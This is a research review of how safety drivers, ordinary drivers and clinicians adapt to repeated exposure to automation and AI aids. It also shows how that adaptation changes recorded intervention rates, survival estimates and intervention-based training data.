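Researchers who test collision warnings often have the car ahead brake suddenly while the participant is looking at something else. Most participants don't expect it the first time. After that, they know it could happen again and may watch the car ahead or keep a foot near the brake. Repeating the event gives more data from each person, but the later data come from drivers who are expecting an emergency.

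Repetition can also change how useful a warning appears. Aust, Engström and Viström (2013), in *Effects of forward collision warning and repeated event exposure on emergency braking*, found that a warning's effect on response times depended strongly on how often drivers had met the event and how closely they were following the vehicle ahead. Ljung Aust, Engström and colleagues, in *Effects of forward collision warning, initial time headway and repeated scenario exposure*, report that the warning and the repetition both affected response times and that the two effects were not additive.

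Suppose drivers first take 1.5 seconds to respond without a warning and 1.0 second with one. If practice makes both groups 0.3 seconds faster, the benefit of the warning is still half a second. But if practice brings the times down to 0.9 and 0.8 seconds, the benefit shrinks to a tenth of a second, because the drivers without a warning now know what to watch for. An average over all the events would then underestimate how much the warning helps a surprised driver. The average could instead overestimate this benefit if drivers need a few events to learn what the warning means.

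Some comparisons between test conditions remain valid when drivers experience the same event repeatedly. Engström, Ljung Aust and Viström gave drivers a task that occupied their working memory and had the car ahead brake repeatedly. With repetition, drivers took their foot off the accelerator much sooner. The memory task delayed this response by 178 milliseconds, and the researchers found no sign that the delay changed with repetition. Someone using only the later events would therefore have underestimated how long drivers took to react the first time, but would have got the effect of the memory task about right.

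Neither repetition nor the memory task changed how long drivers took to move their foot from the accelerator to the brake. Practice seems to have helped people recognise the emergency or decide how to respond, rather than move faster. This makes it hard to correct for practice by measuring a tester's general skill with the pedals.

The effect of repetition also depends on what researchers measure. According to *Driver behaviour in unexpected critical events and in repeated exposures*, drivers in a high-fidelity simulator steered much the same way in a surprise event as in repeats of a slightly modified version. The only significant difference was in how close they were to a collision when they began to steer. Braking generally changes with repetition. In a repeated test, how someone steers around an obstacle may therefore be more representative of a real emergency than how soon they brake.

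Researchers can study the problem by varying what happens before the event of interest. In *Repeated Measures Testing of Driver Collision Warning* (2015), 32 people each faced two collision threats in separate drives. Eight had a warning in both drives, eight in neither, eight only in the first, and eight only in the second. This design allows comparisons between people who faced the second threat under the same conditions but differed in whether they had a warning for the first. With only eight people per group, though, these comparisons can detect only large differences.

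When nothing goes wrong, people also get used to what automation does. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) studied robots that try to influence the people around them, such as an automated car that pulls into a lane to get the driver behind to make room. They found that existing methods worked in the first few encounters, but that people later learned to avoid or ignore the robot. The people in the driving experiment were other road users, not supervisors. But after seeing many abrupt lane changes, a safety driver may also stop reacting to ones that would have alarmed them on the first day.

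### Why reactions can improve while monitoring gets worse

Responding to a takeover request and noticing a silent failure are different tasks, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between these studies. Drivers can hear a takeover request wherever they are looking. They then have to look up, understand the situation and use the controls, all of which can improve with practice. With a silent failure, drivers have to be looking at the road and realise that the car should have reacted by now, and practice with the controls doesn't help until they do.

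The same driver could therefore become faster at responding to takeover requests and slower at responding to silent failures. As an invented example, a driver might at first take 3 seconds to respond to either. After two weeks, the driver might respond to a request in 2 seconds but need 4 seconds for a silent failure because of longer glances away from the road. None of the studies measured both reactions in the same people from first exposure to last, but the pattern is consistent with shorter takeover times after practice and with declining attention to reliable automation.

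Announced handovers may also affect how people monitor. Before their experiment, Nkusi and colleagues thought handovers might remind drivers that the car has limits, or might teach them to wait for a warning instead of watching the road. The faster responses at the barricade support the first possibility, at least for a car that needs help five times in 25 minutes.

When an improved version of an AI hands over less often, the supervisor gets less practice and fewer reminders of the AI's limits. A safety driver might then be slower to notice a silent failure in the new version than the same failure in the old one.

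### How the participants differed from testers

The researchers often encouraged participants to behave like customers. Nkusi and colleagues asked people to imagine that they were driving home after a busy day and to make the journey as comfortable as possible. They had a tablet with a quiz, a radio and videos within reach. The South Korean students were told to tap as many circles as they could, and the Volvo employees had to play their game whenever the automation was on. A professional safety driver watches for faults and has no such distractions, so these studies probably overstate how often a tester would look away.

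Most participants also had little or no experience with the kind of automation they used. Pipkorn and colleagues excluded test drivers and anyone who worked on automated driving, to avoid bias. That makes sense for a study of future customers, but it leaves out the people whose reactions matter most here. Test drivers expect the car to fail, so they should be harder to surprise.

On the other hand, testers get far more exposure. Participants in the city simulator spent about two hours with the automation over five drives, much less than Kowol and colleagues' two drivers spent with their networks. A full-time safety driver could easily spend ten times as long with one car in a week. Changes that are barely detectable after two hours may be much larger after a week, or they may have levelled off during the first day, as trust often does.

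## Safety drivers and clinicians observed at work

Workplace records should show any adaptation that develops too slowly to appear in a simulator study. For professional testers, these records are mainly reports that companies file in California, one thorough crash investigation and a set of interviews. Researchers have observed ordinary drivers and doctors more closely, but those people were using automation for its normal purpose rather than looking for its faults.

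### Reaction times in California

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report their *disengagements* every year. These are occasions when the car leaves autonomous mode because the technology has failed or the driver takes over for safety reasons. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) analysed the first year of reports, from September 2014 to November 2015. The companies had told the drivers, who were trained testers, to take control as often as they felt necessary.

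Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact reaction times. In 652 cases of system failure, their drivers took control in an average of 0.84 seconds. Timing started when the car alerted the driver, so these figures measure how fast testers responded to an alarm, not how long they took to notice a failure that the car did not announce.

Drivers' reaction times rose slightly as the companies' cars covered more miles. The correlation with cumulative mileage was 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google. Both were statistically significant, but mileage accounted for only about 1.5% and 2.6% of the variation in reaction times. When mileage was one standard deviation higher, drivers were roughly a tenth of a second slower, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres.

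Dixit and colleagues attribute the increase to growing trust, though they acknowledge that better technology could have contributed. The mileage is also the company's total rather than each driver's. If a company hired ten new drivers in the middle of the year, its total would keep growing while its average driver became less experienced. Anything else that changed over the 15 months, such as the routes or the kinds of failure, could also look like an effect of mileage. And if a few drivers contributed most of the cases, the p-values make the correlations look more certain than they are.

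The same data give some reason to doubt that testers react much more slowly when alarms become rare. Mercedes-Benz reported about 980 disengagements per 1,000 miles, nearly one for every mile, while Google reported 1.1. If rare alarms slowed drivers much, Google's drivers should have reacted later, yet average reaction times were 0.84 seconds at Mercedes-Benz and 0.83 at Google. The comparison is crude because the companies used different cars and roads, but it doesn't suggest a large effect.

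Later analyses found similar averages. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, used reports from 2014 to 2017 that covered 5,328 disengagements over 1.1 million miles. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) puts the average reaction times from this analysis and two others, including the one by Dixit and colleagues, between 0.83 and 0.87 seconds. If testers had become much slower with experience, the longer record should have had a clearly higher average, unless new drivers kept replacing the experienced ones. Some of these researchers predicted that reaction times would grow as testers came to trust the cars.

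The public reports can't settle the question for today's testers. *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) notes that California required companies to give the driver's takeover time only in early versions of the report. The times are available for 2015 to 2017.

### Disengagement counts

Companies continued to report the number of disengagements. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that the lowest rate for any manufacturer fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. It also points out that the rate may fall because drivers come to trust a car more, even if the system stays the same.

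The reports contain too little information to separate these explanations. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) lists their contents as the vehicle's ID, the date and place of each disengagement, a description of the cause, and the miles each vehicle drove. Researchers can therefore follow a car from month to month, but not a driver. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an analysis of reports from 2017 to 2021 that found them very repetitive and, in many cases, with too little detail to reconstruct what had happened.

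It would help to count car-started and driver-started disengagements separately, since only the driver-started ones depend directly on the driver's response criterion. Boggs and colleagues stressed this distinction in *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*, a study of 159,840 disengagements in California. If driver-started disengagements fell much faster than car-started ones, engineers would have a reason to check whether the drivers' criterion had changed. But this would only be a hint, because a software update can also fix the problems behind one kind of disengagement before those behind the other.

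Dixit and colleagues compared disengagements initiated by the car with those initiated by the driver. In months when the cars disengaged more often per mile, drivers also chose to take over more often, with a correlation of 0.73. They conclude that drivers who experience many failures trust the car less and intervene sooner. This is plausible, and it agrees with the barricade experiment by Nkusi and colleagues, in which people who had experienced handovers intervened earlier. But a month of difficult roads or bad software would also increase both numbers, even if drivers' trust never changed. The two companies' disengagement rates also differed by a factor of nearly 900, and a correlation across both can come largely from that difference.

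Google used simulation to find out which of its drivers' interventions had been necessary. It reported 69 interventions in the first year and simulated what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. Thirteen would have ended in a collision. Google considered the other 56 safety-critical too, for reasons such as the car failing to yield properly to a pedestrian. Google's project later became Waymo, which still used the method for *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), an account of more than 6 million miles of driving.

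Such simulations can correct for testers who intervene too readily, because engineers can discount interventions that turn out to have been unnecessary, but they can't correct in the same way for testers who intervene too rarely. Each simulation starts from an intervention, so engineers can't simulate an error that the driver waited out or smoothly steered around.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report describes a professional tester's attention in unusual detail because a camera in the car had filmed her.

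The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and each time it changed the label it treated her as a new object with no history of movement. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed the software to then hold back hard braking for one second, in case the detection was a false alarm. This resembles a semantic driver's decision to wait for another frame, except that Uber was relying on the human operator to act during the wait if the hazard was real.

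The operator was looking down. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show throughout. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. A car travelling at 45 mph, the speed at which hers approached the pedestrian, covers more than 500 metres in that time. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin a response that could have prevented the crash.

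The NTSB called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", citing research in which people monitored reliable automation poorly. Inexperience is a poor explanation, since she had completed at least three weeks of training and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB also ruled out fatigue as a factor.

The case fits that research, but it can't show that repeated exposure changed the driver's behavior. She might have streamed television at work from her first week. To find out, investigators would need to compare video from her early and late drives. Uber had the cameras for this, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked hers before the crash. The company had rewarded her for her overall performance a few months earlier.

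Other operators used phones too. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rule, retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Its Tempe centre alone employed 254 operators. Uber usually checked a video only after someone had reported a possible violation, so there is no way to know how many others it missed.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Previously, a second operator sat in the passenger seat and recorded the car's unexpected behaviour on a laptop. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver. The NTSB criticised the loss of a second pair of eyes and the extra work for the remaining operator. The change also removed someone who could record an error without having to intervene. If the car hesitated strangely and the driver waited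 for it to recover, the second operator could still note the hesitation.

Uber's software could not predict that a pedestrian would cross the road outside a crosswalk. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Those trips were weak evidence that the software was safe, since an attentive operator could have taken over whenever it failed to react to a pedestrian. Engineers could have learned about the fault from these encounters only by finding out why operators took over or by noticing when pedestrians got out of the way in time.

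When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and limited each operator to four hours a shift in the driver's seat. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. These measures address inattention, but the camera can't detect whether a driver who watches the road closely has learned to ignore some of the car's mistakes.

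### What safety drivers say about their work

Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight companies in China between March and July 2022 for *Work with AI and Work for AI*. The drivers had been in the job for between six months and five and a half years. The interviews are the fullest account of how testers see the decision to intervene.

Employers partly decide when safety drivers take over. One driver said the company wanted its drivers to be less sensitive, because an immediate takeover hides what the car would have done. Another worked for a manager who told drivers to take over as soon as anything felt wrong, so they rarely tested the car's limits. The same car would have more recorded interventions at the second company. If an employer changed its instructions during a test, the number of interventions would also change, even if the car and the drivers'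 habits stayed the same.

Some drivers also set their own rules. One admitted to sometimes letting the car continue when it behaved strangely on an empty road, out of curiosity about what it would do next. This wasn't necessarily bad for the test, because the car would then record the whole mistake, but engineers usually rely on interventions to know where in the recordings to look.

The drivers said that in an emergency they ignored company policy and acted on instinct. Twenty-one of the 26 preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the car's decision might be correct. One said he would do so even after the car had repeatedly been right and he had been wrong. If this is how they behave, experience should mostly affect interventions in mild situations, where drivers have time to consider whether the car will recover. Interventions in obvious emergencies would then be a steadier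 measure of the AI, although there would be far fewer of them.

The drivers said their first impressions changed within days of getting into the car, but one said he took about a year to really know it and that his predictions were still improving. Guo and Yang's trust model, in which each new event counts for less than the last, explains the fast early change better than the year of further learning. Trust in the car as a whole may settle early, while a driver keeps learning how it behaves at particular junctions or in front of certain obstacles. This detailed knowledge would make it especially easy for the driver to compensate for a fault without any record of it.

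Software updates made some of this knowledge unreliable. Drivers said engineers gave them only a rough idea of what had changed, so they had to discover the new version's weaknesses on the road. One said an update caused many strange problems and made the drivers feel very unsafe, so they paid very close attention. Drivers may therefore supervise a new version more strictly in its first days than they supervised the old version in its final days, which would make the new version look worse in comparison.

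Most surprisingly, 24 of the 26 drivers said that supervising the car demanded much more attention than driving it themselves. Few reported any decline in attention over long periods, and some said they became more focused as a drive went on. This seems to contradict the laboratory research on complacency, but the conditions were different. The drivers usually worked for no more than an hour at a time, in busy city traffic, and a mistake could injure them or get them fired.

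Chu and colleagues also suggest that the drivers may have been unwilling to admit to neglecting their duty. Eight drivers said their companies would punish or even dismiss them for an accident. The Tempe crash shows why interviews are weak evidence on this point. The operator there told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the impact, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. Even honest drivers might not notice their glances away from the road getting slightly longer.

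The interviews also suggest why a tester might leave an error out of a report. One driver had repeatedly reported a problem at a certain intersection, and when nothing changed he felt the engineers were ignoring him. Another kept his theories about the car's faults to himself until he was certain of them, because he wasn't an engineer. Neither said he had stopped reporting problems. But if a driver did stop for such reasons, the record would have the same gap as if he no longer noticed the problem, and only talking to him would reveal the difference.

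For some cars, the people who intervene no longer sit in the driver's seat. *Inside AV safety*, an undated page by the outsourcing company TaskUs, describes operators who work from control centres and others who go to a vehicle when it needs manual control. The page is a weak source, and it covers their working conditions rather than how they adapt. But someone who arrives after a car has stopped is poorly placed to notice errors it made while moving.

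### Ordinary drivers over several weeks

Ordinary drivers have no duty to find faults, but researchers can put cameras in their cars and watch them from the first day. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, gave ten volunteers a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, published the results. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car in its lane.

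As the volunteers spent more time using Pilot Assist, they became more likely to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone with it on than when driving manually. With adaptive cruise control alone, they did these things about as often as in manual driving, or less. This suggests that automated steering led to the increase, since drivers using only the cruise control still had to steer.

In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) followed 30 people for six to eight weeks. Each person took home one of five cars that could steer and control their speed. None had used such automation before, and they used it more than 70% of the time. They received more warnings from the system as the weeks passed, which the researchers interpret as a sign of more relaxed monitoring.

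The drivers also came to spend more time on other activities, whether or not the automation was on. Strayer and colleagues think the drivers may have become comfortable with the car. Their finding conflicts with the Volvo study, at least for phone use. One possible explanation is that people tend to turn automation on when the road is easy, which is also when they are most tempted to pick up a phone. Strayer and colleagues designed their study to control for differences in road, traffic and weather, so their result deserves some weight. But 30 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the automation, and the Volvo study had only ten.

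The drivers in the AAA Foundation study also took a test of mental workload on the motorway before and after their six weeks at home. At first, supervising the automation took more effort than driving manually, as most of the Chinese safety drivers also reported. After the six weeks, supervising took less effort than it had at first on the easier stretch of road. This result is tentative because measurements of brain activity did not show the same pattern. If it is right, the close attention that safety drivers describe may fade first on easier roads.

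Questionnaires over the same period showed that drivers became more willing to use the automation without watching it closely, but their trust in it did not seem to explain how much attention they said they paid. A company that tracked its testers' trust might therefore miss a change in how they monitor the car.

Interviews can reveal behaviour too rare to appear in a study of 30 people. When Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed Tesla drivers, they heard accounts of people who began to watch the road like passengers after long use of reliable automation, and even of drivers sleeping at the wheel. These accounts show that extreme inattention happens, but not how often.

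None of these drivers had a supervisor, and nobody expected them to report the car's errors. A professional tester who took both hands off the wheel for long would probably be reprimanded if someone checked the video. The field studies are therefore better evidence of how people's attention changes without supervision than of how a well-run test team behaves.

### Doctors' detection without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection marks suspicious areas on the screen. Doctors who use it are ordinary users rather than testers, but people in either role may become worse at spotting what the AI misses as they get used to its help.

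In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes their study as the only direct evidence of this found in its search. The researchers looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI for routine use.

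| Period | Examinations without AI | Examinations with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Three months after AI | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If it had stayed at 28.4%, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second period. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (confidence interval 11% to 47%).

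The doctors may have become less attentive without the AI, but the study can't establish this because nobody assigned patients or periods at random and each period lasted only three months. According to the review, the season, a longer-term trend or a change in the kind of patients could also have lowered the rate. A change in patients is a particular concern because doctors used AI to examine some patients in the second period. If they tended to use it for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. Adjustment can correct only for relevant differences between patients that the researchers recorded.

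A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, including an adenoma.

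| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. In both groups, the rate after the AI was removed did not differ significantly from the original rate. The experienced doctors are the better comparison with the Polish study. Their odds of finding polyps were 7% lower after removal, unadjusted for differences between patients. The interval runs from 24% lower to 12% higher, so a decline somewhat smaller than the Polish estimate remains possible.

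Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing that could explain the conflicting results. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when their unaided work was measured, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. A doctor who relies on the AI in the morning may search less actively without it in the afternoon, but recover after some weeks of working alone. If so, the decline is a temporary habit and not a lasting loss of skill. The results may also differ because the Norwegian count leaves out growths smaller than 5 mm, which are presumably easier to overlook.

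The averages may also hide individual differences. Three of the experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps less often after the AI was removed than before, and three found them more often. One doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%. Each doctor did at most a few hundred examinations, so changes of this size could be chance, and the trial doesn't show whether some doctors had become dependent on the AI.

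Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, and the best doctors continued to improve. But doctors learn a great deal in three years, which could have hidden a small loss caused by the AI. The Norwegian trial has a milder form of this problem because, for its less experienced doctors, the examinations without AI at the start and end were about 17 months apart on average.

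Nobody knows exactly how using AI would reduce what doctors detect without it. An experiment by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when computer-aided detection was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the computer's marks might search less even when there are none. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* describes the role of focus and gaze as still uncertain.

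If the Polish result reflects adaptation, it matters for any test that relies on doctors to catch an AI's errors. Engineers learn that the AI missed an adenoma only if someone else finds it. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth, and if their ability to spot the AI's misses fell by as much, they would report about a fifth fewer of them even if the AI had not changed.

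## What adaptation does to test results

If doctors report a fifth fewer of an AI's misses while the AI stays the same, its recorded miss rate falls by a fifth. The same happens in any test that counts an error only after a person reacts to it. An evaluator can calculate how much the person's behavior would have to change to produce a given change in the results.

### Recorded errors and real errors

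Let λ be the number of dangerous errors an AI makes per kilometre, and let q be the probability that the tester's behaviour exposes such an error, so that it enters the test record. The recorded rate is

r = λ · q

and the average distance between recorded errors is 1/r. Suppose a network makes 0.30 dangerous errors per km and q is 0.9. The recorded rate is then 0.27 errors per km, or one every 3.7 km. If the testers adapt and q falls to 0.6, the recorded rate drops to 0.18 and the interval grows to 5.6 km. The network looks a third safer although nobody has changed it. Engineers would get the same record if q had stayed at 0.9 and retraining had cut the real rate to 0.20. These numbers are invented, but 3.7 km is close to the 3.34 km between interventions in the first campaign that Kowol and colleagues ran.

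Moderate changes in both drivers' behavior can combine to produce a large fall in q, such as from 0.9 to 0.6. In the simulator, an error counts only if the semantic driver does something dangerous because of it and the safety driver then takes over. If each of these happens 95% of the time, q is about 0.9. If each happens 77% of the time, q is about 0.6.

Adaptation can also raise q. If safety drivers start taking over sooner where they expect a failure, unchanged software will seem to have got worse.

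Even a tester who never changes can have a different q for two versions of an AI, because the versions make different errors. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) points out that when a fixed automated judge decides whether a robot has succeeded at a task, the share of failures it wrongly accepts can change as the robot learns, because training changes the mix of failures. The same could happen with human testers. Suppose an old network makes 80 obvious errors, of which the testers expose 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they expose 40%. The testers therefore record 80 errors in total. If retraining removes 60 of the obvious errors, they record 26. Recorded errors have fallen by about 68%, although real errors have fallen by 60%.

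The number of interventions also depends on how long people keep control after taking over. In simulated tests of *AURA* (2026), a system for sharing control between a person and a machine that navigates city streets, takeovers became less frequent when the researchers assumed that each one lasted longer. If problems arise at 0, 2 and 10 seconds, a person who keeps control for one second each time takes over three times. Someone who keeps control for three seconds takes over only twice, because they are already in control when the second problem arises. A safety driver who becomes warier and keeps control for longer could therefore lower the count without any improvement in the car. This can't have affected Kowol and colleagues' results, because an intervention ended the run in their simulator.

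Interventions not caused by an error, such as those made out of boredom, raise the count. If their rate is u, the recorded rate becomes λ · q + u. Engineers can subtract u if testers label these interventions honestly, but they can't tell from the total count alone which of the three quantities has changed.

### Chance and adaptation in the comparison of retrained networks

In Kowol and colleagues' second campaign, the network trained on corner cases had 11 interventions in 153 km, and the network trained on the original scenes had 13 in 121 km. The corner-case network therefore had 0.67 times as many recorded interventions per kilometre as the other network. The published mean distances give a ratio of 0.56, but the ratio based on total distance is more trustworthy because it includes driving that ended without an intervention.

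How precise is 0.67? If interventions occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a simple 95% confidence interval for the ratio is

0.67 · exp(±1.96 · √(1/11 + 1/13)), or about 0.30 to 1.49

The data are reasonably compatible with anything from a 70% reduction in recorded errors to an increase of almost 50%. If the two networks were equally good, a result favouring the corner-case network at least this strongly would occur by chance about one time in five.

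The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the uneven distances between the original network's interventions suggest that they came in clusters, not at a constant rate.

Adaptation could also account for the difference. The recorded ratio equals the real ratio of error rates multiplied by the ratio of the two q values, so working out the real ratio requires knowing how much more or less readily the drivers exposed errors with one network than with the other.

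| q with the corner-case network, relative to q with the original | Real error rate of the corner-case network, relative to the original |
|---|---|
| 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1.25 | 0.54 |
| 1.50 | 0.45 |

The first row is the fall from 0.9 to 0.6 in the earlier example. If it were correct, the two networks would be equally dangerous. Nobody outside the project can tell which row is closest to the truth without knowing the order of the drives.

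The real effect may be smaller than the one in the first row. The pair must have driven about 170 km before the second campaign began, since they collected 50 corner cases at one every 3.34 km. If most adaptation happens early, as in Guo and Yang's trust model, much of it should have been over by then. But the retrained networks had received 40 times as much training as the first network and probably made different errors, so the drivers may have had to adapt again.

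If the three networks had been equally good and only the drivers had changed, the recorded rates should have fallen in the order in which the pair used the networks. The rates were 0.129 interventions per km with extra pedestrians, 0.107 with the original scenes and 0.072 with corner cases. Adaptation alone would explain these rates well if the pair used the networks in that order, but poorly if they used them in most other orders. With so few interventions, though, chance could easily have reversed two of the rates.

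The retraining may have worked, as Kowol and colleagues conclude. The corner-case network also recognised pedestrians better in the 21 test scenes, and because software calculated that score, nothing the drivers learned in the second campaign could have affected it. But the driving results alone can't show that the network improved.

If the ratio stayed at 0.67, the interval would just exclude 1 after about 560 km of driving with each network. Driving that far would largely deal with the problem of chance, but it would also give the drivers far more time to adapt.

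### Effects on survival analysis

Adaptation affects the weather study in the same way. The hazard in a Cox model is the rate of recorded interventions, so an estimated hazard ratio is the real ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two values of q. Kowol and colleagues estimated a hazard ratio of 0.17 for the universal network. For adaptation to explain the entire reduction, the drivers would have had to expose errors only about a sixth as readily with the universal network as with the baseline. Even at the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.38, q would have to be more than 60% lower. Such a large change seems unlikely, so this result is considerably stronger than the one from the second campaign, although adaptation could still have exaggerated it.

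The Kaplan–Meier estimator depends on two further assumptions. *Reporting of loss to follow-up information in randomised controlled trials*, a survey of medical studies, explains that patients who leave a study must have the same prospects as those who stay, and that prospects must not depend on when a patient joined. In the simulator, each drive corresponds to a patient. If the drivers adapt, a drive late in the campaign is more likely to "survive" than an early one with the same network, which violates the second assumption.

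Kowol and colleagues note that a drive can end for a reason other than the event of interest, such as when someone intervenes out of boredom. If the analysis counts that drive as censored, the estimator treats it as typical of the drives that continued. Boredom can violate this assumption because people probably get bored when little is happening, so the drives they end may not be typical.

Suppose 100 drives have all lasted five minutes without an intervention. Fifty are on quiet streets, where 10% would lead to an intervention in the next five minutes, and 50 are on busy streets, where 40% would. If all of them continue, 25 end in an intervention, so 75% survive. Now suppose the safety driver ends 40 of the quiet drives at five minutes out of boredom. Of the 60 that remain, 21 end in an intervention, so the estimated survival is 65%. The network looks worse because most of the quiet drives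 have left the sample. The estimate would instead be too high if boredom ended drives that were about to need an intervention, for example because the semantic driver had stopped paying attention.

A time limit is less of a problem than dropping out. *How real is the random censorship model in medical studies?* (2017) distinguishes patients who drop out from those still under observation when a study reaches its planned end. The planned end has nothing to do with a patient's health, whereas dropping out may. The 600-second limit in the weather study is a planned end. Nobody can tell from the data whether dropping out was related to risk, because the data don't include what would have happened later to those who left.

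Judging by the published figures, boredom seems to have done little or no harm of this kind to the baseline network's results. The network's survival estimates match the fractions of its 68 drives that were still running, and the estimator would probably have produced less simple fractions if some drives had dropped out early. Either nobody intervened out of boredom with this network, or the researchers discarded the drives where someone did or counted them as corner cases. Counting them as corner cases would make the network look worse, and discarding them would introduce a different bias.

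Researchers can correct for dropout if they have recorded what made it more likely. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology*, which covers studies of how long patients stay on a drug, describes inverse probability of censoring weighting. This method gives more weight to the remaining patients who resemble those who left. In the example above, only 10 of the 50 quiet drives remain, so each would count five times. The weighted number of interventions is 1 · 5 + 20 = 25 in 100 drives, which is correct. The researchers would have needed to record how busy the streets were, which is much easier than measuring a driver's boredom.

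The same two people made all the drives, which is another difficulty. *Accurate and efficient P-values for rank-based independence tests with clustered data* describes one remedy for such data, a frailty model, which adds a term to the Cox model for each person's tendency towards the event. But with only two drivers, researchers could hardly estimate how much drivers in general differ. The term also represents a stable tendency, such as always taking over late, rather than one that changes with experience.

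A stable tendency is less harmful to the comparison, because the same pair drove with every network. To allow for learning, researchers could add the number of hours already driven to the Cox model. But if the pair had finished all the baseline drives before starting on the universal network, hours and network would have changed together, and no model could separate their effects.

### Missing errors and shifted frames in training data

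Developers also use interventions to collect training data, so adaptation can affect the next version of the AI as well as the current one's score. Concealed errors never enter the dataset, so the errors testers still react to make up a growing share of it. Developers may focus on fixing these and leave the concealed ones in place.

When an intervention does occur, the saved images may not show the error. Kowol and colleagues' simulator saves the 30 images from the three seconds before an intervention. Suppose a network fails to label a pedestrian for two seconds and then labels her again. If the safety driver takes over at that moment, 20 of the saved images contain the error. If the driver waits two seconds longer to see whether the car recovers, only 10 do, and after another second none do. Taking over early also reduces the number of images with the error. A driver who anticipates the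 failure and takes over half a second after it begins saves only five, and one who takes over before it begins saves none.

CARLA would still label these images correctly, and a picture of a pedestrian at a crossing is useful even if the network recognised her. The loss would be greater in a system that learns from what the person does. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studied such a system in simulated driving tasks, where software learned from an expert who took over when it made mistakes. The researchers modelled the expert as adding up recent errors and taking over when the total exceeded a threshold. They raised the threshold as the software improved, to imitate growing trust.

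The software generally learned less from late interventions than from early ones. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the expert waits until just before it would crash, the robot learns how to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. Suppose each frame of veering adds 0.1 to the total, at ten frames a second. With a threshold of 1, the expert takes over after about a second. With a threshold of 4, the expert takes over after about four seconds, and a recording of the last three seconds would miss the start of the veering.

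The researchers imposed the rising threshold, so their results don't show that real experts become slower. But when Zhu and colleagues used human experts, delays also arose naturally. Sometimes the expert didn't react in time, and sometimes they may have waited to see whether the software would recover. These experts were more like testers than most laboratory participants are, because their takeovers served to find and correct the software's mistakes.

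An analysis of real takeovers in *Q-OIL* (2026) also suggests that when people intervene is a poor guide to when the error occurred. Compared with the best available action, the software's actions were about as good when people took over as when they didn't. Takeovers instead tended to follow steps in which progress had stalled or gone backwards. A developer who looks only at the last frame before a takeover may therefore find nothing wrong.

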